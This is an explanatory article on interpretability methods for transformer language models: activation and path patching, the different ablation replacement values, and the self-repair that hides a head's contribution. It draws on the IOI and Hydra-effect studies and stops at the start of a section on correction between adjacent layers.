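# Path patching and projection ablation: locating computation in language models despite redundancy

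## Attention heads, the residual stream and interventions on them

Path patching and projection ablation are methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's output, and researchers apply them mainly to transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. In both methods, a researcher intervenes inside the network during a run and measures how much the output changes. Path patching alters what one component sends along one route through the network. Projection ablation removes one or a few directions from the vectors that pass between layers.

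Path patching and projection ablation help find which parts of a language model produce a particular behavior, such as correctly continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The obvious test, removing a part and checking whether the answer gets worse, can be misleading because another part may hold the same information or make up for the loss. To understand this problem and how the two methods address it, we first need to know how information moves through a transformer.

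### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms that interpretability researchers still use. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the sum of the token's vector and a vector for its position in the text. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

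A layer has two parts. Its attention heads run in parallel and copy information between token positions; after them comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. If xₗ is the stream entering layer l, hₗⱼ the output of that layer's head number j, and mₗ the output of its MLP, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σⱼ hₗⱼ + mₗ

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and all of these outputs. A component's contribution stays in the stream unless a later component subtracts it. A late head therefore receives contributions from many earlier components at once, and the architecture allows several of them to supply the same information.

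### What a head reads and writes

At each position, a head multiplies x, a normalised copy of the stream, by three learned matrices to get a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). It then takes the dot product of the query at the position it is writing to with the key at that position and at each earlier one (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up). Each dot product is divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key to give a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much information the head takes from each position.

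The head then averages the values, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. Suppose a head at the final word "to" gives weight 0.9 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John". Its average is 0.9 times Mary's value plus 0.1 times John's, and W_O converts this into a vector that the head adds to the stream at "to". Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and W_O determine what the head copies. An earlier component can therefore influence a later head through its query, key or value, and a researcher may want to test each separately.

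Most textbooks and code instead join the averages of all heads in a layer end to end and multiply the resulting vector by a single large matrix, W_O. Elhage and colleagues showed that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head.

W_O [r₁; r₂; …] = W_O¹ r₁ + W_O² r₂ + …

This is why it makes sense to speak of removing a single head. It also determines where in the computation a programmer has to remove it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out that a head has its own slice of numbers only before the multiplication by W_O. Afterwards, any output number may mix contributions from every head in the layer.

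### From the stream to an answer

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and applies a learned linear map. The unembedding matrix W_U holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the normalised stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, and a softmax over all logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

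The final residual stream is a sum, so each component's share of a logit is almost a separate term. The normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the shares add up exactly only if we hold that number fixed.

### Indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the best-known case study in this field, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such sentences, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The first clause introduces two people, the second repeats one of them (the subject, S) as the giver, and the right continuation is the other one (the indirect object, IO). One can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated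 their sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small reached a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, which is consistent with this because many words other than names can follow "gave a drink to".

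The logit difference ignores those words and cancels the effect of any component that raises both names' logits equally. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust it more than the alternatives in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. But they advise checking the two logits separately, because lowering the wrong name's logit increases the difference as much as raising the right name's logit by the same amount. An intervention that merely damages the model can therefore look like an improvement.

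Finding the components that carry the answer also requires a prompt that has no single right answer. Wang and colleagues made such prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same and a name is still a likely continuation, but no name repeats. Differences inside the model between the two prompts therefore relate to which names appear and which of them repeats.

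### Directions and subspaces

A direction in the residual stream is a vector u of length one. For a residual stream vector x, the dot product u · x measures how much of x lies along u, and the vector (u · x)u is that part of x. For example, if x = (4, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, so the part of x along u is (2.4, 3.2). The remainder is (1.6, −1.2), which has a dot product of zero with u. In its simplest form, projection ablation removes the part along u and keeps the remainder.

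The example deliberately uses a direction that doesn't lie along a coordinate axis. Elhage and colleagues noted that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be more meaningful than any other direction.

The logit difference is also a reading of the stream along a direction. If the stream had only two numbers, and the unembedding vectors were (1, 1) for "Mary" and (−1, 1) for "John", a final stream of (1.8, 2) would give logits of 3.8 and 0.2, a difference of 3.6. The dot product of the stream with (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0) is the same 3.6. The second number doesn't affect the difference because it adds equally to both logits.

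A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions; two independent directions span a plane. If the columns of a matrix U are unit vectors at right angles to each other, the part of x in their subspace is UUᵀx. Each head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without changing each other's information.

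*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that models represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts as directions. There is a good deal of evidence for the weak hypothesis, but researchers have found models for which the strong one is false.

### Patching and ablation

Call the pass on the prompt under study the original run, and the pass on the changed prompt the counterfactual run. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the value it had in the other and lets the rest of the model compute onwards. For a component h, an original prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, the effect of the patch is

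LD(x) − LD(x, with h set to its value on x′)

where LD is the logit difference. Suppose, in the two-number stream, that one head writes (1.5, 1) on the Mary prompt and (0.2, 1) on the three-name prompt. Its contribution to the logit difference is 3.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Patching the second value into the original run lowers the total from 3.6 to 1.0, if one ignores the normalisation and no later component reacts. In a real model later components do react, since all of them receive the altered stream, and path patching exists to control which of them may.

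Noising patches counterfactual values into the original run to test which patches break the behaviour, and denoising patches original values into the counterfactual run to test which patches restore it.

The choice of counterfactual determines which components patching can locate. If the second clause begins "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", the right answer becomes "John" and the head might write (−1.5, 1). The same patch would then lower the total to −2.4. For the factual recall prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a counterfactual about the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while an Italian translation locates those that handle the language. Patching does not detect components whose output is the same on both prompts, even if the model needs them.

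Ablation replaces an activation with an uninformative value, and there are three common choices of value.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, so (1.5, 1) becomes (0, 0). This removes the information about Mary and also the constant 1 that raised both names, although later layers may depend on that constant.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. If the head writes (0.2, 1), (−0.3, 1) and (0.1, 1) on three of them, the average is (0, 1), which keeps only what is constant across the prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

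Resample ablation replaces the head's output with the value, for instance (−0.3, 1), that it takes on another input drawn at random. The later layers then receive a vector that the head actually produces, but the random draw adds noise, which has to be averaged out over many draws. The method differs little from activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for any patch from a counterfactual run into the original one; in the narrower sense, the patched value comes from an unrelated input rather than a matched prompt.

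### Why intervene at all

Plotting a head's attention pattern takes less work than these interventions, as does training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from an activation, but neither shows that the model uses what the researcher finds. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions, and others in which removing the most attended tokens often changed little. A successful probe shows that information can be recovered from an activation, but later layers may not use that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with a true/false probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, against 6% for an equal number of features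 that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Probes can also miss information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports image models in which patching certain middle-layer tokens flipped the predicted count of objects, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. An intervention avoids both errors because the researcher changes the activation while keeping the prompt and weights the same, so any change in the output must come from the altered activation. Showing such an effect is still a limited claim. Huang ranks claims from weakest to strongest as correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role, and places the measured effects of removing heads in GPT-2 small at the third level.

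## What removing a whole attention head measures

The simplest head ablation sets everything a head writes to zero and runs the model again on the same prompt. Kadem and Zheng credit the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little to accuracy. The method takes only a few lines of code. A fall in performance can be evidence that the model needs the head, but the strength of that evidence depends on where in the computation one inserts the zero, how one measures the fall, what one compares it with, and whether zero is a sensible replacement value.

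### Zeroing one head

Let rⱼ be the attention-weighted average of values that head j computes at some position, before the multiplication by W_O. Ablating the head sets rⱼ to zero at every position, and the layer's attention output becomes

W_O [r₁; …; 0; …; r_H] = Σᵢ≠ⱼ W_Oⁱ rᵢ

The other heads in the layer run in parallel with head j, so removing it leaves their outputs unchanged. The removal takes W_Oʲ rⱼ out of the residual stream, and therefore out of the input to every later component that reads from the stream.

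The same rule works for newer models that use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. Each head still has its own slice of the input to W_O, so *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) computes each slice's width by dividing the input's width by the number of heads.

Suppose a head writes the name "Mary" and also a signal that some name has occurred twice. One later head uses the name, another uses the repetition signal, and a later MLP works properly only if the constant this head usually adds is present in the residual stream. Zeroing the head disturbs all three, but the logit difference measures only their combined effect. We can't determine from it which information the model lost, which later component needed it, or how much of the damage came from using zero as the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not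 Robust* (2024) treats the replacement value as one of six choices that define an ablation. The others are how finely to divide the model, which type of component to ablate, at which token positions, whether the intervention destroys or restores the behaviour, and which set of components it covers.

### Where the zero has to go

For example, a layer might have two heads whose slices hold one number each, r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 3. W_O turns the first into (2, 2) and the second into (3, −3), and the layer adds their sum, (5, −1), to the stream. Removing head 1 should leave (3, −3), but zeroing the first number of the layer's output gives (0, −1). This deletes the first number of both heads' contributions and leaves the second number of head 1's contribution in place.

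Huang found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn, once correctly, before W_O, and once incorrectly, after it, and recorded how far the log-probability of the right word fell. The correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different in the two versions. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no heads in common.

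Both versions produce a plausible ranking with the same head numbers, so no one would notice the error from the results alone. Huang's code therefore checks before the experiment that the requested head's slice becomes zero, that all other slices keep their values, and that the original output returns once the intervention is switched off.

### Accuracy, controls and task specificity

A correct ablation can still give a misleading answer if the measure of its effect cannot change. GPT-2 small got 0.0% on a control task of simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, so its accuracy on that task could fall, but accuracy may stay the same when the right word only becomes less probable. The mean log-probability of the right word in the copying task was −0.83 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), which corresponds to a typical probability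 of about 44%. A further loss of 0.4 nats would lower that to 29%, and the right word could still rank first. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability.

The next problem is selection, because among 144 heads some will have a large effect by chance and rank near the top. Huang chose the top five heads on 100 examples and tested them on another 100, where removing one of them had an average effect of 0.412 nats. The average was 0.029 nats for 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 nats for another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 2,000 sets had an average effect as large as that of the chosen five. The comparison within layers matters because four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can spread through almost the whole model.

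These heads clearly affect copying, but removing them may harm the model in general. Huang tested this by subtracting each head's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The difference for the chosen heads was 0.139 nats, so roughly two thirds of the damage also appeared on a task unrelated to copying. About 8% of the random sets showed a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 examples per task. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and the p-value rose to 0.274.

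The addition task is an awkward control because the model never solves it, and removing a head may only make numbers in general less likely. DistilGPT2 did pass the same test, with a difference of 0.492 nats compared with 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, though, the experiment supports an effect on copying but not a role specific to copying.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a more specific effect when it zeroed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Performance fell by 40.6% on GSM8K and by 60.2% on arithmetic, but by only 1.0% on general tasks. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and had almost no effect on arithmetic.

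### Zero as a replacement value

Huang used only zeros and acknowledges that part of the effect could come from the unusual activation rather than from the missing computation. To see how, split a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, does:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average over some reference prompts, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation keeps.

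Part of μ comes from the architecture. In GPT-2, each head adds a learned bias to its values. The attention weights sum to one, so averaging leaves this bias unchanged, and it adds the same vector to the head's output at every position on every prompt. The later layers learned their weights with that vector present, which may be why Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice.

Removing a constant can even affect components that never read it, because each layer normalises the stream first. Suppose the stream at some position is (3, 4) and the head supplies the constant (0, 4). If the next layer normalises by dividing by the vector's length, 5, it receives (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the head leaves (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0), so the first number grows by two thirds although the head never wrote to it.

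The size of this problem varies. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* replaced the outputs of the same five Llama heads with their means, performance fell by 36.3% on GSM8K and 55.4% on arithmetic, close to the drops from setting them to zero. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the variable part of the heads' output. One can't know this in advance, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means.

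One difficulty with mean ablation is choosing which prompts to average over. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces a head's output with its average at the last token over 29 tasks when testing learning from examples in the prompt. When testing ordinary text prediction, it uses the head's average over natural text instead.

An informal forum post illustrates both difficulties. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. This small network re-expresses the residual stream as a few active features out of many thousands. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 of that layer lowered the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested that the head drives the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. These effect sizes come from a single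 run on one layer of one model.

The author concludes that the apparent one-head circuit was an artefact of zeroing. That may be right, but the mean came from the same test prompts, all of which contained a repetition, so it could have preserved some of the signal that a word had occurred before. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over prompts without a repeated name. The feature also sits directly after layer 12, with only that layer's MLP between it and the head. Zeroing may have removed a constant contribution to the feature without pushing many later components into an abnormal state. Finally, the code printed with the result attaches the intervention to the output of the attention module, where Huang found the error, but indexes that output as if the heads were still separate, so it is unclear exactly what the author replaced. A useful next test would be to take the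 mean over prompts without repetitions and apply it before W_O.

A small effect under mean ablation is no easier to interpret. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software library for such experiments, mean-ablated three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the right name in the IOI task. From the last word, these heads direct 81%, 74% and 46% of their attention to that name, but the logit difference improved slightly when they were ablated, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads can make up for a missing one, so the result doesn't mean the three heads contributed nothing.

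Resample ablation can insert specific wrong information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an extreme example from Pythia 2.8B, where researchers had found a circuit that identifies an athlete's sport. They had tested the circuit by mean-ablating the connections outside it. When the 2024 paper resampled these connections instead, the share of prompts on which the right sport beat two alternatives dropped to zero. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time, so the inserted values probably pushed the model towards the wrong sports. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) draws one replacement per head and uses it both before and after another ablation, to limit the noise from random draws when comparing the two states.

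### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt a model's performance. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or that conflicts with the rest of the stream. Suppose a model relies on a single component to choose between two answers. If the component's information is removed and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, the loss is log 2, about 0.69, which measures what the component contributed. If we instead insert the component's value from a prompt with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

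To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least harm. Write M(x) for the original model's prediction on prompt x, and M(x, a) for its prediction when the component has the value a. The optimal constant is

a* = argminₐ g(a), where g(a) = Eₓ[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

The loss L measures how far the altered prediction is from the original, and E is the average over prompts. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For a head, they search for the constant input to W_O, so the result stays in the subspace the head can write to.

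Li and Janson's main result is that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower average loss than a*. A fixed replacement, such as zero or the mean, has loss g(a) for one value of a. Resampling draws a at random, so its loss is an average of g(a) over many values. Neither can be smaller than the minimum of g, which is g(a*). Since all these methods remove the same information about the prompt, they attribute any loss above g(a*) to spoofing.

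They measured the size of this excess for the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The comparison includes patching from a matched three-name prompt.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
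| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, using a better constant than zero as the replacement removes almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. Zeroing also ranks the components differently from patching, with a rank correlation of 0.590 between the two. A researcher who looks only at the most important heads could pick different ones depending on the replacement value.

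Li and Janson discuss two limits of the method. If a component normally conveys exact information, there may be no neutral value for it, so any constant would give the rest of the model some wrong information. The search may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model was not using before. Li and Janson consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because unused mechanisms would waste capacity, but the concern matters wherever a model has several ways to reach an answer. A low optimal loss shows that the rest of the model can perform well without the component's information, given a favourable constant, but the intact model may still have been using that information.

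In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, circuits found with values from counterfactual prompts scored better than those found with optimal constants, which did about as well as those found with mean values. A matched prompt therefore remains a strong choice for testing a specific contrast between two prompts, if one can be constructed. Optimal ablation is more useful for behaviours with no obvious counterfactual.

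### Two interventions on the same heads

The replacement value also determines which information the experiment tests, as an experiment on number ranges shows. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", using numbers from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. To find the heads that use the first number, they tried three replacements for each head's output: its value from a run with a different number, its value from a run with random noise added to the number's token vector, and zero.

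For two heads, 5.6 and 6.1 (layer 5, head 6 and layer 6, head 1, counting from zero), the first two interventions had very different effects. Without intervention, the model gave a numerical continuation 88.1% of the time. With noise, this fell to 82.5% for head 5.6 and 83.9% for head 6.1. With another number patched in, it was 88.0% for head 5.6 and 88.3% for head 6.1.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the word before the hyphen is a number. Every number would then produce much the same signal, so patching one number over another would change almost nothing. Noise can turn the input into something that doesn't resemble a number, which would weaken the signal. They present this as speculation, and drops of four to six percentage points are modest, but the results for all heads together fit the explanation. Noise in every head lowered the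 share of numerical continuations to 26.9%. Patching every head from another number moved the predictions as a whole further from the original than noise did, but the share was still 88.1%, so the model was mostly predicting different numbers.

The patch tested whether a head passes on which number the prompt contains. The noise tested whether the model needs the head to receive a recognisable number. Zeroing tests what happens when the head writes nothing. A researcher would want to include heads 5.6 and 6.1 when studying why the model predicts a number at all, but exclude them when studying how it chooses the upper end of the range. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that patching singled out fewer heads than noise did, but without knowing the true mechanism they could not say which selection was closer to it. All three interventions change the head's output for every later component at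 once, so none identifies which component used it.

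## Redundancy and self-repair: why a small effect does not show that a head is unused

Ablating a head removes its own contribution to the output and also changes what later components contribute. These two changes can nearly cancel, so a head that supplies most of the answer may seem to matter little. To interpret a small total effect, we need to measure the two changes separately.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

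Let h be a component's activation on the original prompt and h̃ the value that replaces it. Let m stand for the original activations of all other components, and m̃ for the activations they take once h̃ has replaced h. If Y(h, m) is the output we care about, such as the logit difference, then

Total effect = Y(h, m) − Y(h̃, m̃)

Direct effect = Y(h, m) − Y(h̃, m)

Indirect effect = Y(h, m) − Y(h, m̃)

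Ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect on the output. Measuring the direct effect requires ablating the component while freezing every other component at its original value. Measuring the indirect effect requires leaving the component intact and giving the others the values they would have had if it had been ablated. If the output is a plain sum of contributions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. This is only approximately true in a real model because of the final normalisation.

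In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied these causal-inference concepts to language models. They subtract in the opposite order, so their losses are negative, and their formula for the indirect effect takes the other components' values from a different prompt.

Only a component at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next word, since information at an earlier position needs a later head to carry it forward. At the last position, one can calculate the direct effect on the logit difference without running the model again:

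Direct effect = (h − h̃) · (w_right − w_wrong) / σ

Here w_right and w_wrong are the unembedding vectors of the two names, with the fixed linear parts of the normalisation folded in. σ is the number the normalisation divides by in the original run. For zero ablation, h̃ is zero and the formula gives the head's original contribution to the logit difference. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

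### A toy model

Suppose the input is x = 1, and head A writes 2x and head B writes x along a direction u, so the signal along u is s = 3. A later head C writes 0.7(3x − s), and the output is s plus what C writes. In the original run, C writes 0.7 × (3 − 3) = 0, so the output is 3.

Zeroing A lowers the signal to 1. C now writes 0.7 × (3 − 1) = 1.4, and the output is 2.4, so the total effect of A is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. If we freeze C at its original value of 0, the output falls to 1, so the direct effect is 2. The difference of 1.4 is self-repair, which restores 70% of A's contribution. The indirect effect is −1.4, because keeping A but setting C to 1.4 would raise the output from 3 to 4.4.

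Zeroing C alone is also misleading. It changes nothing because C writes 0 while A is intact, but C supplies more than half of the output once A is removed.

Head C is a backup that contributes only after another head's contribution is lost. Head B is a simpler kind of redundancy, a parallel copy that writes 1 whether or not A is present, so it doesn't repair anything. But if the output is a logit difference, B alone keeps it positive when A is zeroed and C is frozen, so the right name would still have a higher logit than the wrong one.

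A different case is an eraser, a head D that replaces C and writes −0.7s, which normally removes most of the signal. In the original run, D writes −2.1 and the output is 0.9. Zeroing A lowers the signal to 1, so D removes only 0.7 and the output is 0.3.

| Later head | Original output | Output with A zeroed | Output with A zeroed and later head frozen | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
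| None | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup C | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Eraser D | 0.9 | 0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 2 |

The backup and the eraser produce the same total effect, direct effect and self-repair. To tell them apart, we need the later head's contribution in the original run, which is 0 for C and −2.1 for D. Even if no later head or MLP changes its output, the final normalisation can also offset a loss by dividing the remaining stream by a smaller number.

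In real models, several heads often share a function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the model's gain from repetition. The losses were smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%). In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a community of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the gain, while ablating the same number of heads from outside it removed 2.9%. This doesn't show that all 443 are needed, because ablating a control set that shared only 222 heads with the community removed 90.5%. Where ablating the top five had little effect, either parallel copies or backups could explain the result, since the experiment did not freeze the other heads.

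### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking their account of the IOI task. The first version of their paper, from November 2022, reports that the logit difference fell by only 5% when they mean-ablated all three heads that copy the right name, which they call name movers. This fits the *MURANO* result described above.

Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effect of every remaining head in the damaged model. Some heads that had contributed only slightly to the right name now contributed the most. Two others, 10.7 and 11.10, normally lower the logit of the name they attend to. In the damaged model, 11.10 lowered the right name's logit less than before, and 10.7 raised it. Both kinds of change contributed to the repair.

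Eight heads had a direct effect above 2% after the ablation and no other role in the circuit. Wang and colleagues call them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four attended to names and copied them much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names about equally, one favoured the subject, and one attended to the subject's second occurrence.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that the backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text with no ablation, unlike head C in the toy model, which does nothing until another head fails. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, and something between their layers normally prevents the backup heads from acting on it.

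### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested whether self-repair also occurs in a larger model and on another task. They used a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole layer of attention heads or one MLP with its values on 15 other prompts, then recorded the logit of the word the intact model ranked first.

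McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. This is surprising because ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also damage later computations. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right word than before. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Most other attention layers barely changed, but several late MLPs that had been lowering the top word's logit lowered it less.

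McGrath and colleagues measured the repair by summing the changes in direct effect across all later layers and comparing this total response with the ablated layer's direct effect. At middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit, as in the toy model, and restoration was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. Attention layers accounted for more of the repair after early ablations, while at layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less. At that layer, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response, which measures how predictable the response was rather than how much of the loss it restored.

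These results come from one model and one kind of prompt, and removing a whole layer is a large intervention. They don't show whether removing a single head would cause the same response, or whether the response would be as regular on ordinary text.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda addressed both points. They resample-ablated individual heads in several model families while the models read ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. With losses counted as positive, their measure is

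Self-repair = direct effect − total effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The measure is negative when later components make the drop larger, which Rushing and Nanda treat as damage rather than repair. Because a head contributes little to most tokens, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest.

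Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the loss from ablating them. Multiplying total effects by a constant factor based on the 70% from the Chinchilla-type model would therefore not correct for self-repair.

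Imperfect repair matters less if the aim is only to sort heads into important and unimportant. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, so they would still be classed as important even if repair hid much of their contribution. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified, especially if the amount of repair differs between them.

### Repair by the final normalisation

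Some of the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured came from the final normalisation. If S is its divisor before the ablation and S′ its divisor afterwards, and nothing else downstream changes, the right token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × direct effect

Here the direct effect is the head's lost contribution, measured with the original divisor. For example, suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The first term adds 0.3 and the second subtracts 0.51, for a total change of −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

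The divisor shrinks because a head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, especially when several components support the same token. Removing the output then shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Each layer of this model runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head, and any repair must come from it.

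Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They divided the repair on each token by the head's direct effect and capped the ratio between 0 and 100%, because the uncapped ratios were often extreme. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise measurement. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

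Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a much smaller role for normalisation, attributing to it at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The choice of measure may explain part of the gap. Rushing and Nanda measured a single logit, whereas Ahmad and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of two answers. In the formula above, normalisation contributes more when the measured quantity is larger. A 2% change in the divisor adds 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.5. The interventions also differ, since replacing an activation with its value for the opposite answer need not shorten the stream.

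Rushing and Nanda traced some of the remaining repair to individual MLP neurons that normally lower the right token's logit. In Llama-7B, the final MLP has 11,008 neurons, but the most responsive one made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons change with the prompt, so one can't list them and ablate them in advance. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons changed slightly in opposite directions, and their effects largely cancelled out.

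### Correction between adjacent layers

The erasing MLPs and neurons raise the possibility that much of what looks like a response to damage also happens in an undamaged model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for such activity in seven model families. They calculated the cosine similarity between the vector each layer adds to the residual stream and the vectors the other layers add. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

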